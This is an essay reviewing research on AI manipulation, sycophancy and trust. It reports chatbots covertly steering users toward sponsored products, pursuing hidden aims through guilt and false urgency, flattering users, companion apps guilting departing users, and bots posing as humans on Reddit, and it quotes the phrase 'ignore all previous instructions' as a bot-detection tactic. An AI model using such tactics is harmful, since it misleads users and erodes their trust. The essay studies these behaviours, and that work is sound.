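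In 2025 Noggle extended the account to pressure by adding the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. A parent makes this mistake by buying the phone to stop a teenager's nagging while still thinking it is a bad idea. But another parent, nagged in exactly the same way, might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth €300, and so make no mistake.

### Definitions written for AI

Philosophers developed these accounts with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that might manipulate people without their designers wanting it, and discusses four features that a definition of manipulation could include.

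| Feature | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the system's reward in training | A system may never act on the incentive, or may copy manipulation from novels without having one |
| Intent | The system's behavior looks like planning toward an objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure it |
| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | People don't understand most software, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance counts |
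| Harm | The person would have been better off without it | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

This approach is most useful when nobody planned the manipulation. Suppose a video service rewards its software for keeping people watching. The software may learn on its own to steer them into long series, because people who have already watched six episodes don't want to feel they wasted the time.

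But requiring all four features would exclude some clear cases. A health app that invents a dying patient to scare someone into quitting smoking manipulates that person even if it saves their life. An incentive alone would be far too broad a test, because it would include software that chooses maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and is supposed to do so.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative outputs, so that developers don't have to establish a model's intent. A reply is manipulative if it is likely to influence someone by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage their decision-making. The paper lists mechanisms that developers can look for, such as flattery, false expertise, fearmongering and cherry-picking.

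The damage manipulation does is separate from any bad outcome. Good arguments can persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. The outcome is harmful, but nobody manipulated the cook.

Almost any wording triggers some mental shortcut, so whether it is manipulative depends partly on why the speaker chose it. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. The surgeon has to put one of these first, so neither order seems manipulative in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview still has no excuse. A definition based only on outputs leaves out the surgeon's reason for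 choosing the wording.

### A chatbot that gives only one side

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a proposed charge for driving into the city centre. It mentions cleaner air and faster buses, and everything it states is true. It never mentions the cost to people who work nights, when no buses run.

If the chatbot introduces itself as part of the campaign for the charge, this is ordinary advocacy, and users know to look elsewhere for the other side. If it introduces itself as the city's information service, the selection is hidden, and users will probably give the benefits too much weight. This counts as manipulation under both the hidden-influence account and Noggle's, provided that someone chose the facts for this purpose. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a mechanism, but their definition also needs to account for what users think they are getting.

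Models often present facts selectively without being told to. In the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, 34.3% of ordinary replies used framing, presenting information in a way that favours one way of seeing it. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall.

One of their examples is a depressed student who is behind on assignments. The model replies that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, then suggests asking the college about support. The figures are persuasive because they make seeking help seem normal. But the suggestion is open, easy to refuse and probably good for the student.

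Avoiding the other side's arguments is harder to defend. Frantzi and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was told to hold that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons given by 91.7% of people who already agreed but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. People still rated this version about as persuasive as the others, but it changed opinions less than the version with the opposite view, so the evasion doesn't seem to have worked especially well.

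### A chatbot whose operator earns a commission

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and was reportedly earning about $100 million a year from them within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Users can fairly easily recognize a labelled advertisement next to an answer, but it is harder for them to tell when the system prompt instructs the model to favour one company's products. The same paper describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, given a mild instruction of this kind, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

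*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works on people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the shop, with one of five leading models running the chatbots.

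| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

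The detection score combines whether people noticed any bias with whether they could name the sponsored books. With the chatbot that had instructions only to persuade, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

Most people therefore failed because they didn't notice anything, not because they suspected the wrong books.

Showing sponsored books first made little difference, so the persuasion came mainly from what the chatbot wrote. Telling the chatbot to hide its purpose reduced sponsored choices by about a third, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as they did with the search engine.

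The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reported standard errors give a range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1, so labels may help somewhat. But over half of the people who saw labels and a warning still chose a sponsored book. Under the hidden-influence account, the labelled chatbot no longer manipulates people who understood the label, even though it is almost as effective as the unlabelled one. The low detection score suggests that many people didn't connect the label with bias in the chatbot's advice.

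It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. When Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 in exchange for their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. Most people stood by their choice, which is some evidence against a large loss of autonomy. However, the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average and people didn't pay for them, so a traveller who paid double for a flight would have more reason to complain.

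Users have at least one defence, though it only helps those who think to use it. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request to put the options in a table defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models.

#### Hidden aims in everyday advice

An operator's hidden aim can also affect advice unrelated to shopping. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in Britain and the United States to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 exchanges, and rated the statement again.

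In four of the six groups, GPT-4o had a hidden aim and could use tactics such as guilt, flattery and false urgency. The aim was harmful in two of these groups, for example making the person more dependent on AI, and beneficial in the other two. The remaining two groups had a neutral assistant.

The odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high for people whose chatbot had a harmful aim (an odds ratio of 2.01). Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. For example, if 30% of the others moved that way, about 46% of the people with a harmful chatbot would have. The chatbots with beneficial aims may also have widened the gap by pushing people in the opposite direction.

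Shen and colleagues then tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion in text. Only one of the nine measures these methods produced correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). GPT-4o did better when asked to predict each person's final rating from the transcript, with a correlation of 0.46, but its predictions were still off by an average of 14.3 points. Someone who always predicted no change would have done almost as well, because beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction across all six groups, including those with a neutral assistant.

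Operators may not need to tell a chatbot to use manipulative tactics. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) on financial and emotional decisions, in which a chatbot given only a hidden aim was nearly as effective as one also given explicit psychological strategies.

### A chatbot that learned to agree

Developers often train models by having people compare replies, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer agreement, the model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "noticeably more sycophantic", as Frantzi and colleagues recount.

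A man is angry that his sister forgot his birthday and believes that only she needs to apologize, although he forgot hers too. A chatbot tells him that his feelings are valid and that he is right to wait for her call. He becomes more certain of a mistaken belief, but no one set out to mislead him.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that such replies are common. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other users had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

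The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined receiving either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people talked with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the differences on seven-point scales.

| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
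|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The effect may be partly because these replies mentioned the other person less often. Neither comparison included people who got no advice, so part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people more self-critical. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized.

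Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and changes of opinion, but the conversations they studied were about politics. The finding may not apply when someone asks whether they behaved well, because agreeing with them also answers their question.

Repeated use may affect relationships too. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who had discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to feel understood by those closest to them. By the end of the study, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. Given a choice of chatbots, most people chose the sycophantic one because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

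Definitions of manipulation differ most on unintended sycophancy. Susser and colleagues require an intention to influence someone covertly, so it doesn't qualify. El-Sayed and colleagues include sycophancy among the mechanisms they list, whether or not anyone intended it. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, sycophancy clearly involves an incentive, but it is unclear whether it involves intent.

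### A chatbot that uses a confidence

Suppose a woman tells a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, that Sunday evenings have been hard since her mother died. A few weeks later, at eight o'clock on a Sunday evening, the app offers her a more expensive subscription without telling her why it chose that time.

Hiding the reason matters here, but so does what the app is offering. A friend who remembers the same remark might also call on Sunday evening without explaining why, and few people would object. Her grief is a good reason to offer her company or the address of a bereavement group, but it gives her no reason to pay more for an app, though it may make her less able to refuse. The hidden-influence account and Noggle's both explain why this looks like manipulation.

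Companies have been able to detect such moments for years. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that allegedly described how the company could tell when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

Good evidence supports some of the steps. Chatbots can get people to confide in them, especially by responding with sympathy and stories. Timing can also matter. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. When users said goodbye, the apps responded with an emotional appeal roughly four times in ten. Some appeals made the user feel guilty for leaving, while others hinted at something the user would miss.

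The team then tested such appeals in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective appeals increased people's activity in the app after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The ratio may exaggerate how much longer people stayed, since someone who gets a plain goodbye has little reason to keep writing. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The appeals also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so they may not benefit the company.

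But the apps in this study reacted to users saying goodbye, which requires no knowledge of their private lives. There is much weaker evidence that appeals work better when they draw on what a person has confided. In the largest test, using information about a person made a chatbot's political arguments less than half a point more persuasive. In the study by Shen and colleagues, giving models a detailed profile of each person didn't consistently help them predict how far that person's beliefs would move. The profiles probably would have helped if people's backgrounds strongly affected how they responded.

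Those profiles contained personality scores and life goals, but nothing the person had confided, such as having had a bad week. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which a system that adapted to the user's mood had shorter and more persuasive conversations, which suggests that a person's current state may matter more than their general traits. A direct test would compare the same chatbot offer made at a random time and at a moment chosen using something the person had confided earlier. This kind of manipulation is plausible, but without such a test there is no good evidence of how well it works.

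### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

If manipulation requires a conscious wish to control someone, a language model may be incapable of it. But Carroll and colleagues discuss a more limited definition of intent, under which a system intends an action if it chose that action over alternatives and, given its model of the world, none of them would have served its goals better. This is hard to check in a language model because researchers can't observe its goals directly.

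Researchers can change the circumstances and see whether the model's behavior adapts. If a travel assistant switches which hotel it praises whenever the commission moves to a different hotel, its praise depends on the commission and not on the rooms. That would show what the whole arrangement is for, but not whether the model has intentions of its own.

The philosopher Michael Klenk requires less for influence to count as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that manipulators are negligent because they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons for that person to do what the manipulator wants. A company that trains a chatbot only to bring users back, and never checks whether its advice helps them judge their situation, fits this description well.

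Klenk's account implies that a company manipulates its customers if it cares only about sales, even when it gives them honest comparisons because those sell best. That seems odd, since the customers get good reasons for their choices. The account is more convincing as a test of whether an operator behaved responsibly than as a test of whether a particular reply was manipulative.

Operators' responsibility differs across the four cases. An operator that orders a chatbot to promote a partner's products under the guise of neutral advice intends the influence, just as it would if it gave the order to an employee. So does one that tells a supposedly neutral chatbot to leave out the other side of an argument, or to wait for an evening when the user is lonely.

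Much of the responsibility for sycophancy lies with the developer who chose what to reward. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer intention from the designers' aims or the product's purpose, or could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases. Developers can no longer believably claim that nobody foresaw sycophancy, as they perhaps could have in 2020, because OpenAI has withdrawn a model for it and researchers have measured its effects. Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

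An operator that rents a model from another company can't control how the developer trained it, but it can test the finished chatbot. It could randomly assign consenting users to the chatbot with or without the operator's commercial instructions, then compare what they choose and whether they still want what they chose after reading the instructions. This would be a better test than only scanning transcripts for manipulative language, because such scans barely predict how far people's beliefs move.

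## Whether people learn which chatbots to trust

People rarely notice when a chatbot makes things up, but they could learn from experience which chatbots are reliable. Calibrated trust means relying on a source in proportion to its accuracy. Someone with calibrated trust would follow a chatbot's recipes if they usually worked and ignore its bus times if they were often wrong.

### Trust and reliance

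Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Reliance is behavior, such as taking a medicine because a chatbot recommended it. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone may doubt a chatbot's medical advice but follow it anyway because they can't afford a doctor.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people both accepted wrong answers from a chatbot (overreliance) and rejected right ones (underreliance). In the study, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong, so trust made no clear difference overall.

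Following a chatbot as often as it is right isn't enough either. Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of yes/no questions right, and someone follows it 70% of the time but chooses at random when to do so. They will be right when they follow a correct answer or reject a wrong one:

(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58

They would get 58% of the questions right, compared with 70% if they always followed the chatbot. To do better than 70%, they need a way to tell when it is wrong.

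### What a conversation reveals

A conversation gives people more to judge than a bare answer does, because they can ask for reasons, raise objections and notice contradictions. Research on human advisers suggests that people can sometimes recognize bad advice without learning the right answer. For example, most people will realize that an adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 knows little about history, even if they couldn't give the correct date themselves.

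But conversation can hide mistakes. People often hesitate when they are unsure, while a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently and confidently as a right one. Friendliness may also make people less critical. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm version of their chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with this version. Warmth probably makes people more agreeable in general, since the effect was almost as large for right answers, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

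### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on whether people learn from an adviser's record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, if someone in a canoe floating in a swimming pool drops a rock from the canoe into the water, does the pool's water level go up or down? It goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a preliminary test, only 19% of students got this right.

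Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

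The first experiment had 123 participants, all psychology undergraduates at one American university. They learned the right answer after each conversation. The second had 128 students, who did not get this feedback. In both, the final question was one the student had felt unsure about.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using a final question that each student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer on that question. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer.

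| Final question | Switched when the adviser had always been right | Switched when it had been right half the time | Switched when it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Sure and correct, hints with feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
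| Sure and correct, hints without feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

The 67% and 21% are evidence that people learn to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones, as the paper's abstract emphasizes, but everyone in those two groups who switched gave up a correct answer. The 67% had learned from experience that the adviser was reliable, and it then misled them. A dishonest operator could do the same by having a chatbot give good advice until people trust it, then bad advice when it matters.

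The abstract also reports that, without feedback, 48% of people followed the always-wrong adviser and 38% followed the always-right one. With about 50 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35, 95% interval roughly −10 to 30 points). The experiment therefore doesn't show that people preferred the worse adviser, but it also shows no sign that they had learned to avoid it. The second experiment also suggests they hadn't learned this, because its three groups switched at almost exactly the same rate.

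#### Following an adviser they distrusted

Students in the first experiment who received feedback noticed that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still followed it on the final question. Chance explains part of this, because about 40% would have been expected to switch anyway when they were so unsure. But when a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is very useful, because people can choose the other answer, and most of the students did not.

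They also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. On average, they thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters outside the experiment because a chatbot that makes mistakes about physics may still give good advice about hotels, while one instructed to mislead people may be wrong exactly when its operator benefits.

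#### Hints and human advisers

Conversation made the adviser much more persuasive. In the third experiment, 42% of students who talked with it switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw a hint. Even an adviser that was always wrong persuaded 21% of people in conversation, about as many as the 25% persuaded by a hint with a perfect record.

The adviser's record mattered for hints too, so people don't need a relationship with a chatbot to learn from its record. They may judge it by whether it has been right, much as they would a fuel gauge. However, the experiment was too small to rule out that conversation adds to this learning.

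In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. These figures include conversations where the adviser supported the answer the person had already given. In first conversations where the adviser and the person disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 50%.

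This doesn't show that people trust AI more than people in general. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought they had an AI. The human advisers also had no special knowledge and had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Even when that answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. An adviser who knew the subject, such as a physics teacher, would probably have done better.

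A good record made GPT-5 more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when it had been right on every earlier question and 55% when it had been right on half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers' weak explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of having been right.

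#### A limited truth advantage

People might not need feedback if they could recognize false arguments as they heard them. To test for this truth advantage, Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the adviser's record could not affect the comparison. The models persuaded 81% of people when arguing for a right answer and 71% when arguing for a wrong one.

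Almost all of this difference came from people who were sure of their own answer. The estimated truth advantage was about 17 points for people who were 90% confident and 1 point for those who were 50% confident. People tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, so the truth advantage is smallest when they need it most. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Initial answers that participants were at least 90% confident in were wrong 45% of the time, though the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong.

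### Why trust persists

In the third experiment, students without feedback resisted some of the false arguments. During the first four conversations, the adviser won 81% of its disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But students who had repeatedly heard false arguments were no less likely to follow the adviser at the end. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

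Trust in a bad chatbot may persist because people start out willing to rely on it, and their doubts about particular answers don't accumulate into doubts about the chatbot. Reliance falls when something outside the conversation shows people that the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, feedback reduced the always-wrong adviser's success in disagreements from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The second experiment found no such decline without feedback.

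Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI "starts high and is lost rather than gained". The evidence that people lose trust is stronger than the evidence that they don't gain it. In the third experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded 67% of students who received feedback but only 38% of those who didn't, so seeing that it had been right probably increased their reliance on it. When people were unsure of their own answer, about 90% followed the adviser even without feedback, which left little room for feedback to increase reliance.

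The participants had little reason to be careful, because the researchers didn't pay them for correct answers. The study also took place in one session and used questions that few people feel strongly about. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot about abortion may react differently.

An adviser that is wrong four times in a row is also unusually easy to catch. If a chatbot is wrong in 5% of its answers and someone checks one answer in ten at random, they will find an error about once every 200 answers:

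1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) = 200

### When people find out that a chatbot was wrong

Outside an experiment, how soon people find out depends on what they asked.

| When the result is known | Examples | Obstacles to learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly | A recipe, a spreadsheet formula, directions to a station | Few, as long as people notice and remember the failures |
| Late | An investment, a diet, career advice | Luck and other causes also affect the result |
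| Never, unless someone checks | A political claim, a historical fact, a guess about why a friend stopped calling | Daily life seldom corrects the answer, and some questions can't be settled at all |

If someone follows a chatbot's cake recipe and the cake fails to rise, that is useful feedback on the chatbot, although the oven may have caused the problem. Investment advice is harder to judge by its results. Suppose one chatbot's share tips beat the market half the time, no better than chance, and another's beat it 60% of the time. After five tips, the first chatbot has a 50% chance of having been right at least three times, and the second has a 68% chance. If each tip takes a year to play out, five years of results would hardly help someone tell which chatbot is better.

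Health questions can fall into any of these groups. A cream may relieve an itch within an hour, while a diet's effect on the heart may take decades to appear. Many illnesses also get better without treatment, so someone who takes a useless remedy for a cold will probably recover and may credit the chatbot that suggested it.

Quick feedback on a chatbot's answers about one subject could also give people false confidence in its answers about another. Someone who has relied for months on a chatbot that writes working spreadsheet formulas may assume it is also accurate about immigration. Jones and colleagues used similar questions throughout, so they could not test whether people carry trust from one subject to another.

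### Checking the answer

People can get feedback on a chatbot's accuracy by checking what it tells them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a built-in tool would encourage this. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

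*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to a more or less conversational assistant and also varied the verification tool. Some people had no tool, some saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong, some had a button they could click to check the answer, and some had to click the button before continuing.

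People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people see machines as mechanical and unable to exercise judgment or understand emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to see the assistant this way, and so more likely to trust it.

Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to check the answer did so. The tool reduced trust only among people who clicked the button; the warning icon alone did not reduce it. When clicking was optional, those who clicked may already have been suspicious, so the check may not have caused all of the difference. Requiring everyone to click avoids this problem, but people might find it tiresome with repeated use.

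The assistant in this experiment always gave false information, so lower trust was always the right response. To test whether such a tool produces calibrated trust, researchers would also need to include correct answers and see whether people still believed them. A tool that made people doubt everything would lead them to rely too little on the assistant when it was correct.

Whether someone checks a chatbot's answer may depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan and colleagues let participants look up anything and recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and whether the chatbot's answer was right had no significant effect on checking.

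Checking ordinary websites did not clearly make people more accurate either, but consulting another AI did. The websites may not have helped because the researchers deliberately chose questions with misleading search results. A second chatbot may be less useful when both chatbots rely on the same false article.

### What people say about trusting chatbots

Surveys find that most people don't trust chatbots for news, but chatbot users are much more likely to. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey, 20% of people said they trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else. In Britain, only 6% of people trusted chatbots' answers, according to Press Gazette.

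Users may have learned from experience that chatbots are fairly reliable, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether people's trust is calibrated, because it didn't measure the accuracy of the answers they received.

Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. The share who actually come across it could be higher, because people can report only the errors they recognized, or lower, because some may have mistaken accurate news for false news.

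Some users try to check what chatbots tell them. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and a little under half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how much they check.

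People seem to value chatbots for health information even when they doubt its accuracy. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health-related reason. Of these, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% found it somewhat helpful and only 5% found it unhelpful. But in an earlier Pew survey, 23% of users said the health information they got from chatbots was not too accurate or not at all accurate, according to Healthcare Dive. Frequent users were much more likely than occasional ones to call it highly accurate (45% compared with 13%).

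People's actions after getting information are better evidence of reliance than their ratings of it. About 42% of Americans who had used AI for advice about their physical health never followed up with a doctor or other health professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, which cites a March 2026 poll by the health research organization KFF. Not following up could be sensible for a mild cold but dangerous for chest pain.

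## Whether chatbots undermine trust in online communication

Someone who gets a wrong answer from ChatGPT at least knows that a chatbot wrote it. On a forum or in a text message, people usually assume they are dealing with another person. If that assumption becomes unreliable, the damage could extend beyond the people who talk to bots and affect information integrity, meaning the accuracy and traceability of the information circulating in a society.

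The argument that chatbots do this kind of damage has five premises:

1. Chatbots can change what people believe. In experiments, a single conversation often moved political opinions by around 10 points out of 100, although most of the effect faded within months.
2. Some models can do this about as well with false claims as with true ones.
3. People can't reliably tell that they are talking to a machine or that it is misleading them.
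4. Governments, companies and campaigns can use chatbots to reach large numbers of people cheaply.
5. People who know all this begin to doubt genuine messages too.

If the first four claims are true, false beliefs should spread. The fifth leads to a separate conclusion, that people will trust each other less online. That could happen even if few false beliefs spread, because people can worry about bots they have never encountered.

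### Telling people and machines apart

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 students and 158 online workers. The interrogator chatted with both on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine about half the time.

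| Machine | Instructions | How often people picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a specific character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Play a specific character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (follows fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

The character was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The basic instructions only told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some facts about the game and recent news. Adding a description of whom to imitate took GPT-4.5 from being fairly easy to spot to seeming more human than the human participants. An operator who wants to fool people can write such a description in a few minutes.

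Interrogators usually recognized ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist from the 1960s, as a program, which shows that they weren't just guessing. But in almost a quarter of its games, they picked ELIZA over a real person as the human. One interrogator did so after deciding that the other player, who was human, was too hostile to be a real person.

Most interrogators made small talk, which didn't help much, and asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. They did best when they said something bizarre or typed "ignore all previous instructions". People who used chatbots often, or knew a lot about language models, were not consistently better at telling chatbots from humans. So experience may not be enough, though these were short conversations between strangers. Friends can ask each other about last summer, and a bot posing as one of them would need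 to know the answer.

The interrogators also knew that one of the two was a machine. People on a forum usually aren't looking for one, which should make it easier for a bot to pass as human there.

More recent evidence suggests that making a chatbot seem more human can make it less persuasive. In the contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies. People then rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it lost its lead over the coached debaters. A bot is most persuasive when it sends 300 words in under a second, but that also makes it most conspicuous, so anyone who wants to use one secretly has to give up some of its advantage.

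The third premise also concerns whether people can recognize that a chatbot is misleading them. They are even worse at this than at recognizing a chatbot, since their suspicions in those contests were almost unrelated to how many of the chatbot's claims were false.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether people would notice bots in ordinary online discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes awards a "delta" to the comment that changed it. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder.

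No one on the Reddit forum had agreed to take part in the experiment, but the researchers told the model that users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes bots that posed as a trauma counselor, a sexual assault survivor, and a Black man who disagreed with Black Lives Matter.

iAfrica quotes a draft of the results, which put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones. It also said that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This is some of the best evidence that people don't notice bots when they aren't looking for them, although someone who suspected a bot may simply have scrolled past.

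The comparison with human commenters is weaker. People weren't randomly assigned to hear an argument from a bot or a person, and the bots may have differed from the average commenter in effort and timing as well as skill. ChangeMyView also attracts people who are open to changing their minds. Other researchers can't check any of this properly, because the team never published the full study.

#### What happened afterwards

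The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. They told the members and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the work. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, which were not binding.

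The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university also promised stricter reviews, including coordinating with online communities before such experiments.

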